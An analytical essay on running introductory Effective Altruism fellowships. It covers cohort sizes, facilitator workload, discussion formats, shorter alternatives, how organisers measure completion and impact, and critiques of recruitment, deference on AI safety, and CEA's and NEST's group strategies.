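Organisers disagree about the best cohort size. CEA preferred fewer than six participants in 2021, according to Chua's *Should you organise your own introductory EA program*, but now allows up to eight. The group at Northeastern University's London campus raised its limit from six to ten and found that conversation flowed better, but another organiser found that discussion was deeper in groups of four to six.

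Absences are the main risk for a small cohort. Suppose each person attends 82% of sessions, as in Yale's summer 2021 course, and absences are independent. In a cohort of four, two people or fewer will then turn up about one week in seven, or roughly once per course. With eight people this almost never happens. Six or seven is a sensible starting size, and it leaves room to merge cohorts if people drop out.

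Cohorts can also change from week to week. Yale's 2020 course met as a whole on Zoom, then split at random into four rooms, so nobody was stuck with a quiet group or a weak facilitator. Javier's group reshuffled too, but the same people often ended up together, and feedback was mixed. Participants met fewer people than they might have, but got to know those they did meet often better. Reshuffling also requires everyone to be free at the same time. Small local groups can instead pool their applicants. Germany's national program, which works with local groups, had about 100 applicants in each of its latest rounds, according to the *German EA Intro Program Report Summer 2023 and before*.

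For spring 2021, Yale recruited some facilitators who had been good in discussions but whose only experience of EA was the previous term's fellowship. CEA asks more of its own volunteers. Its *EA Virtual Program Facilitator Application* includes a trial task and a recorded interview, which together take up to 40 minutes, and some applicants also have a live interview. New facilitators then attend training. Groups can use the materials that McCurdy made for about 100 online facilitators and published in the *Group Discussion Facilitator Training Guide* (2021).

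Princeton's figures show how much facilitator time a large course needs. Bluhm does not give its length, so this sum assumes CEA's eight weeks and weekly hours, with facilitators preparing once even if they lead two cohorts:

- Discussions: 14 cohorts × 8 weeks × 1.5 hours = 168 hours
- Preparation: 10 facilitators × 8 weeks × 2 hours = 160 hours
- Total: 328 hours, or about 33 hours per facilitator

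Someone with one cohort would spend 28 hours and someone with two would spend 40. A six-week course would need 246 hours in all.

The 130 sign-ups average just over nine per cohort, but some people who sign up never start. If Princeton kept the same proportion of sign-ups as Javier's group, it would have about 111 participants, or eight per cohort. Reducing that to six would take 19 cohorts and another 60 hours of discussion. CEA is also short of facilitators at times, and warns on its facilitator sign-up form that it may give one volunteer up to four cohorts if it would otherwise have to reject promising applicants.

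### The weekly discussion

CEA's *What's the point of the Introduction to Effective Altruism Program?* asks facilitators to get participants talking to each other. An older guide to the course, *Running Program Sessions*, gives a sample plan for a 90-minute session: five minutes for arrivals, ten for an icebreaker, 30 for discussion, five for a break, 30 for an exercise and more discussion, and ten to finish. It recommends giving participants at least 20 minutes to get to know each other in each of the first two sessions, and having them raise their hands to speak in groups of more than four.

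When a meeting goes quiet, a facilitator can ask whether anyone disagrees, or what the argument would mean for a donation or a career. Yale had participants type questions into the chat and vote on them. Afterwards an organiser called on someone from each room to report back, who could pass to someone else in the group.

Facilitators should be careful with scripted questions. One scripted question in the older guide is whether we should set priorities as a doctor does when there are too many casualties to treat, and the answer supplied is "Yes!" A facilitator who steers towards that answer will discourage people who disagree. It helps to distinguish "some would argue" from "my personal opinion is", as the same guide advises.

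A Yale participant once dropped out after another participant was insensitive during a giving exercise, and the group has since put a moderator in every breakout room.

It is harder to fix the problem of participants not doing the readings. One option is to run an exercise that needs no preparation, such as one in the older guide. Half the cohort chooses between saving 400 lives for certain and a 90% chance of saving 500. The other half chooses between 100 deaths for certain and a 90% chance of no deaths, with a 10% chance of 500. These are the same choice, but people often take the certain option in the first version and the gamble in the second, which gives everyone something to discuss.

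A Hungarian group replaced the homework with reading during sessions. It lengthened sessions to two hours, about half for silent reading and half for discussion, in blocks of roughly 20 minutes. About 40 people took this version over two rounds. Everyone could contribute, but the group covered much less material. Attendance improved only slightly, if at all, because people skipped sessions for reasons other than the homework. Participants who read in the session wanted more time to talk and wished they could read at home, while those with homework often hadn't done it and wanted to read in the session. The organiser ended up preferring homework for most groups, and in-session reading for very busy people or technical material.

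Falling attendance is easiest to deal with early. Javier recommends tracking it closely, contacting people who may be about to drop out, and offering make-up sessions to those close to finishing. Two participants in Javier's group stopped one session short of graduating. Javier's facilitators stayed for 15 minutes after each meeting to compare notes. If a cohort never gets going, the organiser can close it and move the members who are still keen to other cohorts.

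### One-to-one meetings and socials

In a one-to-one meeting, an organiser can answer questions that a participant won't raise in the group, and suggest people to meet or opportunities to apply for. Yale put booking links at the bottom of every email in summer 2020, and 14 of the 15 fellows signed up for at least one meeting. In 2021, only 7 of 15 did.

Northeastern's London organisers made a point of getting to know every participant. They left time to chat before and after sessions, and organised dinners, pub nights and study sessions. In *Running a Project-Based Intro Fellowship* (2024), Alistair Bugg reports that participants then began inviting their friends. Getting to know people this way takes time, and it can be overdone. One organiser who had done similar work in a Jewish student community recalled that people there found excessive helpfulness off-putting, and advised getting to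 know someone before offering career help.

### Whether eight weeks is too slow

Ashley Lin, who was helping to run the fellowship at the University of Pennsylvania, made the best-known case against the standard format in *We need alternatives to Intro EA Fellowships* (2021). Lin had once stayed up all night reading 80,000 Hours, and argued that an hour's conversation a week can make that kind of excitement fade. Lin also argued that students lose track of the ideas between meetings and that the busiest ones can't commit to eight weeks. Short sessions also leave no time for the long late-night conversations Lin thought were important for big changes.

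Lin proposed four alternatives: a three-day retreat, a self-paced course, a three-week sprint to find the most promising students, and a course built around activities. The sprint's weakness is that it depends on spotting promising students quickly, and Yale had just found that it couldn't demonstrate an ability to do this.

In the replies, Mauricio argued that the course was already light on content, and that people rarely absorb a claim like "maybe animals matter" from a brief summary because they need time to check arguments and return to them. An organiser at the University of Chicago agreed that the course felt slow and said some fellows wanted to start applying the ideas around week five, but doubted that new students would sign up for a retreat with strangers and worried about safety with so little vetting. Another commenter suggested letting keen students read ahead while still attending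 the weekly discussions. Any group can do this with almost no extra work, and it solves much of Lin's problem.

Several groups have tried shorter courses. One commenter's group ran a four-week version and raised the weekly workload from about 2.5 hours to four, which made 16 hours in total instead of the 20 in an eight-week course at the old rate. The group still covered most of the material. Claremont's students fitted the course into 3.5 weeks of the winter break and let participants choose which meeting to attend each time. Aaron Scher (2022) recommends this format in the *EA Claremont Winter 21-22 Intro Fellowship Retrospective* but warns that flexible scheduling may work less well during term. The University of Chicago's *Introductory Fellowship* lasted six weeks in autumn 2025.

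Rachel Weinberg (2022) estimates very roughly in *Intro Fellowship as Retreat* that running the fellowship as a retreat takes 1.7 times as much organiser and professional time per participant as the usual format. But newcomers meet several experienced people and don't have to treat one facilitator as the authority on EA.

Northeastern's London group kept weekly meetings but added a project, after a year in which attendance fell and participants complained that the course was too much like an ordinary reading group. The organisers wrote a workbook in which each week's task contributed to a final project, and replaced the last two weeks with a poster session and time to finish the project. About 60 people came to the closing event, compared with fewer than 20 before.

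Bugg reports fewer dropouts and more people doing the readings. But the organisers had also made the event compulsory for participants, redesigned their publicity, enlarged the cohorts and put far more effort into building friendships, so nobody can tell how much the project contributed. If the course followed CEA's order, the two weeks they cut were those on criticism and careers. A group that copies the idea should move that material earlier.

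### The last session and afterwards

CEA's older guide sets aside much of the last session for a feedback survey. Holding the survey during the meeting gets replies from people who would ignore an email, but it takes time participants could spend on their plans. Javier's participants wanted more help with careers, though the group had already matched them for one session with facilitators experienced in their chosen fields.

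The organiser should decide what comes next before the course ends. CEA's guide to activities after an intro fellowship, announced in *Launching the new EA Groups Resource Centre*, includes ready-made syllabuses. Yale's summer 2021 organisers asked their most promising participants to facilitate in the autumn and invited everyone to a retreat. Facilitating gave people a weekly reason to stay involved, made them learn the material properly, and provided leaders for the group's next cohorts. Javier's group had five participants join its executive board, although some of its board members were already serving when they took the course.

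## Judging the results and the recruitment model

An organiser can measure completion and satisfaction within a week of the last session. Retention takes about a year to measure, and changes in career or giving can take several. Those changes matter most because the course is meant to help people do more good, but by then many other things have influenced the participants.

### Completion and satisfaction

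Completion rates vary widely. Nearly everyone finished Harvard's Arete Fellowship in its first year, while an online discussion group run by EA Philippines in mid-2020 had 31 sign-ups and 15 graduates. A high rate suggests that the course fits participants' schedules and that they don't mind coming. A high rate is weak evidence of anything more, because a group can raise its rate by accepting only the keenest applicants.

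Participants who answer surveys tend to be happy with the program. Chua and Abele reported that people in two early rounds of CEA's online course rated their likelihood of recommending it to a friend at 9.15 out of 10 on average. But usually only about 30% of participants answered, and those who dropped out were probably less likely to do so, so the true average may well have been lower. For example, if the other 70% would have given it a 6, the average across all participants would have been about 6.9.

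The wording of the question also affects the results. Two organisers arranged one-to-one calls between 44 people on the online course and members of the EA community. Participants rated the calls 8.2 out of 10, but only 21% said they would be very disappointed to lose them, against a benchmark of 40%. About a fifth had useful skills and wrote that they were considering an EA-related career change, but the organisers suspected that some wrote this to get a better match. A group that wants honest feedback should ask people, including dropouts, what they would miss.

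### Counting graduates

The number of graduates is a reasonable measure of demand. Dutch organisers have kept approximate national figures covering university groups, a national course and CEA's online program. They also track new pledges to Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members promise to donate a tenth of their income.

| Year | University fellowships completed | All intro courses completed | New 10% pledges |
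|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Not given | 45 | Not given |
| 2022 | 291 | 402 | 40 |
| 2023 | 212 | 298 | 36 |
| 2024 | Not given | 190 | 56 |

University completions fell by 27% between 2022 and 2023, and completions of all courses fell by more than half between 2022 and 2024. Group organisers reported far less interest in EA programmes than before, but a lot of interest in AI safety programmes. The collapse of FTX in November 2022 may explain part of the fall, but 2022 was also an exceptional year, with almost nine times as many completions as 2021.

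Pledges rose in 2024 while completions were still falling. One Dutch organiser attributed this to the large intakes of earlier years, whose members were now making commitments. That is plausible, but the figures don't link pledges to graduates, and some of the people pledging may never have taken a course.

By the Centre for Effective Altruism's (CEA's) own counts, the number of fellowship graduates at the universities in its intensive pilot rose from 113 to 235 in 2025, and the number of highly engaged members rose from 36 to 84. These are increases of 108% and 133%. CEA printed them as 209% and 233%, apparently because it gave the new figures as percentages of the old ones. Dividing the 84 by the 235 doesn't give a conversion rate, because someone who was highly engaged in 2025 may have taken the fellowship years earlier, or never.

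Applications at the pilot groups had also risen, from an average of 14 in autumn 2023 to 32 in autumn 2024, according to Joris, who ran CEA's University Groups Team. CEA had started mentoring the organisers in July and held a planning retreat for them in August, so its support may well have helped. But the 2023 figures were incomplete, and two of the groups had received no applications that year. One forum commenter suggested looking at elite universities outside the pilot, which would help separate the effect of CEA's support from a general recovery.

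### Careers and donations

CEA also estimates that about 2,700 people held a high-impact job in 2025 and had engaged with a CEA programme in the previous three calendar years, up from about 2,250 in 2024. CEA finds the jobs on LinkedIn and doesn't claim to have caused all the career changes. Engagement can mean as little as clicking a link in a newsletter, and about 30% of the growth came from professionals who already had such jobs when they first engaged. The total can't show how much the intro course contributed.

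Surveys of people already in EA can show how many members came through a course, but they miss most people who took one and left. Even for members, it is hard to tell which experience led them to get involved. Ashley Lin, who criticised the format in *We need alternatives to Intro EA Fellowships*, had taken a fellowship but thought it might not have been enough without a summer retreat a couple of months later. A survey that covered only fellowships would count Lin as a success for the course.

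EA Philippines tried to exclude from its 2020 figures results that would have happened without the course. Among its 15 graduates, an organiser credited the course with a student group president, another core member of that group, two people who took the 10% pledge and three new volunteers. The organiser left out two other volunteers who would probably have helped anyway. More groups should go through their graduates this way, although an organiser who has put months into a course is not a neutral judge. Most of the results were also people helping to run EA groups, which is only useful if those groups then achieve something else.

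The Centre for Effective Altruism cites Giving What We Can's estimate that each 10% pledge leads to an extra $15,000 of high-impact giving over its lifetime. The graduate in session two's exercise would give $240,000. The estimate is presumably so much lower because some people stop giving and others would have given anyway. An organiser who counts every pledge at its full value will greatly overstate what the course achieved.

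Comparison groups are also missing outside EA courses. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an evaluation specialist checked 17 programmes that train people for AI safety work. None published a comparison group or followed up rejected applicants.

### Why good numbers can hide a small effect

Take an invented fellowship with these results:

- 40 students start and 34 finish, which is 85% completion.
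- A year later, 12 of the 34 are still involved, which is 35% retention.
- Six of the original 40 have changed their career plans or started giving a tenth of their income.

The organiser has six success stories. Suppose the group turned away another 40 equally keen applicants for lack of room, and five of them did the same things anyway after reading 80,000 Hours or talking to a friend. The course then made a difference to about one person. If the group ran six cohorts at 28 facilitator hours each, it used 168 hours, which is 28 hours per success story but 168 hours per person whose plans changed because of the course.

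By the same reasoning, a course with poor retention can still be worthwhile. Someone who never attends another event but gives to a good charity for 40 years counts as a loss in the retention figure.

A group with more suitable applicants than places could test this by drawing lots and following everyone up, including those who missed out. Yale's group had a good opportunity to do this when 80 people applied for 16 places. But the difference between six and five in the invented example could easily be luck, and so could most differences on a single campus. A trial would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20% in the share who take a significant step, at the usual 5% significance level. CEA's online course is probably the only version large enough, and CEA would have to follow people for longer than one round.

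### When facilitators leave criticism unanswered

Even a course that changes many people's plans could be a bad way to recruit if it puts off people it should attract or persuades the rest for poor reasons. One well-known critique on the EA Forum came from a student who already knew about EA but stayed away from the university group because its friendliness seemed excessive.

The student described a friend who took an intro fellowship at another university. In the first session, the facilitators laid out the basic arguments and asked for criticism. When the friend offered some, they thanked him but had no satisfying answer, then built on the claims he still doubted without ever revisiting them. The friend later used "too EA" to describe something that appears to let people choose for themselves while pushing them in one direction.

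The critique then imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice has met many persuasive people with strange ideas, so she disputes an assumption. She is thanked but gets no answer, and is unimpressed. Bob lacks direction and would like the arguments to be true, and he is thrilled. An organiser who wants as many highly engaged members as possible will spend more time on Bob. If many groups do this, EA gradually loses people who are good at finding flaws in arguments. Organisers may not notice, because people who leave rarely explain why.

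A commenter agreed, and added that this would be just as damaging for a group that only wanted to recruit AI safety researchers, because that field needs people who can raise a sensible objection on first hearing an argument. The commenter didn't expect facilitators to have every answer, but thought they should know the common objections, say when the course will return to one, and admit when a point is new to them and explore it.

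A second-hand story and a thought experiment can't establish how often this happens. But an end-of-course survey would probably miss it, since the most annoyed people are likely to have left by then. CEA's syllabus also makes it easier to postpone doubts by saving them for session seven. A facilitator can keep a list of unanswered objections and open each session with one, which takes five minutes.

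### Choosing AI safety on trust

In *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023), a former president of Columbia's EA group argues that many students make AI safety their priority without working out why. The author took the group's fellowship and, three months after getting involved, went to San Francisco for an EA conference and a retreat. Almost everyone there called AI safety the most important cause. The author knew too little to argue and came home "a self-proclaimed longtermist who prioritized AI safety".

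Later, while leading a cohort, the author asked five participants in the final week which problem they thought was most pressing. Two said AI safety, two global health and one climate change. Neither of the two who chose AI safety had any background in it. The author urged those two to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and did not follow up with the other three.

This small case is more informative than the post's general claims. Three of the five still put another problem first after the course, so the tilt towards AI came from the organiser's choice of whom to encourage. A group that does this every term will fill up with people who care about AI, even if its facilitators never push anyone. The author partly concedes this, and suspects that people become highly engaged mainly because they already held similar views.

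Deference isn't a fault in itself. A participant who gives to a charity because GiveWell recommends it is deferring too. The author accepts that everyone has to defer to some extent, but objects to groups that praise careful comparison of causes when few of their members do it. The post also suggests that something has probably gone wrong whenever a newcomer with no AI background puts AI first. That is too strict, especially now that concern about AI is so common. A better test is whether the person can explain the argument and say what would change their mind.

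Commenters disagreed about the remedy. One thought AI safety was now large enough to have its own movement, so that EA could be a question with several possible answers. Another replied that people who reach AI safety through EA's principles shouldn't have to leave EA to act on them. That commenter had worked at the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught ways of thinking in similarly intense workshops, and had never known its staff to use the workshops to promote a cause. A retreat run that way would meet most of the objection.

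### The word "fellowship"

Some critics think the name "fellowship" misleads people. One forum user saw no difference between an intro fellowship and a reading club except exclusivity and branding, and guessed that the word was meant to create prestige. Another replied that the application and the expectation of regular attendance make people more committed, and that a group can have both while accepting everyone. But this user agreed about the prestige, citing comments by members of Harvard's group. The first user was happy with clear expectations and suggested calling it a "seminar" or "reading group" instead.

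*EA groups should rename intro fellowships for better clarity* adds that the word "fellowship" can sound religious or too official. It recommends Georgia Tech's name, "Effective Altruism Introductory Seminar", or "IDEA Program", which Louisiana State University's group used. IDEA is a poor choice because some Dutch groups already use it for their in-depth course.

This objection is the easiest to deal with. CEA no longer calls its online course a fellowship, though it still used the word for campus courses in its 2025 figures. A group can call its course a seminar and keep the application form, and the only loss is that the course looks slightly less impressive on a CV.

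### A reporter at the last session

A student reporter visited the final meeting of Yale's fellowship in December 2022, a month after FTX collapsed, and described it in The Yale Herald's *The Future Fund Runs Out* (2024). Four fellows met with their leader to discuss criticism of EA. The leader reminded them that the group worked better when everyone did the readings. The room went silent when the leader opened a guide modelled on other EA curricula and began asking questions.

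The reporter saw EA as insular, with "a unified ideology, tight-knit community, and set curricula", and as stronger on thought than on action. One quiet meeting at the end of term is weak evidence for that, since any weekly seminar can go quiet. But the reporter's account fairly shows how a scripted discussion of criticism can look from outside. A session in which participants bring their own objections would probably look better and teach them more.

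Asavari Saigal, a board member, gave The Yale Herald a more favourable account. Saigal joined the fellowship from India in the summer before university, and felt it was less about learning new ideas than about finding people who already thought the same way. That fits the Columbia author's suspicion that courses mostly find people who already agree. Saigal also said the fellowship succeeds if people leave with some opinion on how to do good and think about it more often, whether or not they stay in EA. By that standard, most of the retention figures that groups collect don't show whether the fellowship works.

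### What a group should be for

The Network for EA Support & Training (NEST), which Matt Reardon and Sarah Bluhm founded in 2026, takes a similar view. It objects to groups that act as recruiting funnels for particular organisations or fields. A funnel introduces many people to an idea, and a few of them become more involved. NEST wants groups to help people decide for themselves which problems matter most, why, and what to do about them. It expects some of these people to end up in high-impact jobs, but does not aim for that.

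Reardon's *Opening a Soul-Saving Shop* (2026) explains how this would work. Organisers pose questions and fill in missing context, but don't pitch causes or jobs. One-to-one and small-group conversations come first, and readings and talks exist mainly to give people something to discuss. Organisers write reading lists around their own interests. Reardon thinks a group should consider itself wildly successful if 2% of the campus engages meaningfully.

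NEST plans to work closely with only a few North American universities. It offers coaching, workshops, full-time organisers and grants of up to $20,000 for group expenses. The Columbia author felt that a large salary for running a student club was strange and did little to improve the work, so would probably object to paid organisers.

NEST's approach still involves recruitment. At its suggested stall, students throw darts or do push-ups to determine how much the group gives to a charity they choose, then fill in a form where they can opt in to a mailing list and a one-to-one meeting. *Opening a Soul-Saving Shop* also warns that EA could fail to reproduce itself if its members hide their moral motivation. And NEST's version of a pluralistic group rests on four tenets, one of which is that all sentient beings are equal. Many thoughtful people reject that, so a group that treats it as settled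 will lose some of the disagreement it wants. One of NEST's aims, that people understand about 200 concepts well, would be easy to test with a short quiz before and after a course.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) also says it wants open inquiry, but it works on a much larger scale and sets numerical targets. It says its mentoring programme has supported more than 600 organisers in 43 countries. *Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program* (2024) sets out more intensive plans for groups at ten top universities. By 2026–27, each should have at least 50 students a year completing an intro fellowship and at least eight new, highly engaged people taking significant action. If the pilot still had ten groups in 2025, its 235 graduates averaged about 24 per group, less than half the target of 50.

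CEA calls these groups "principles-first", meaning that they teach ideas such as scope sensitivity and impartiality without committing to a cause. It doesn't want organisers to chase the targets naively, and said in 2024 that overzealous organisers were no longer much of a problem. But an organiser with a quota of eight committed people still has a reason to favour those who are less sceptical, so CEA should check whether the sceptics stay.

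CEA has also acted on part of the proposal to give AI safety its own movement. The CEA Groups Team (2024) reported in *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team Been up To?* that it had set up a separate organisation to support AI safety groups. Students who only want to work on AI can now join one of these groups on many campuses. These groups should make it easier for an EA group to treat AI as one cause among several, but they may also draw away some students who would once have applied for the intro fellowship.

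CEA's strategy for 2025 and 2026 centres on growth. Engagement with its programmes grew by 20–25% in 2025. It set a growth goal of 10–15% for 2026 and plans to be more ambitious from 2027, with the emphasis on people who make a contribution on the scale of a career change. It accepts that fast growth could attract bad actors or weaken the quality of discussion. It also considered the eight-week format for its career bootcamp but rejected it.

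The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) does not yet model how much of this activity would have happened without it. Rory Fenton, who joined in January 2026 to lead CEA's evaluation work, told a commenter on its growth report that measuring career changes and donations was a top priority, but that it was too early to say how CEA would do it.
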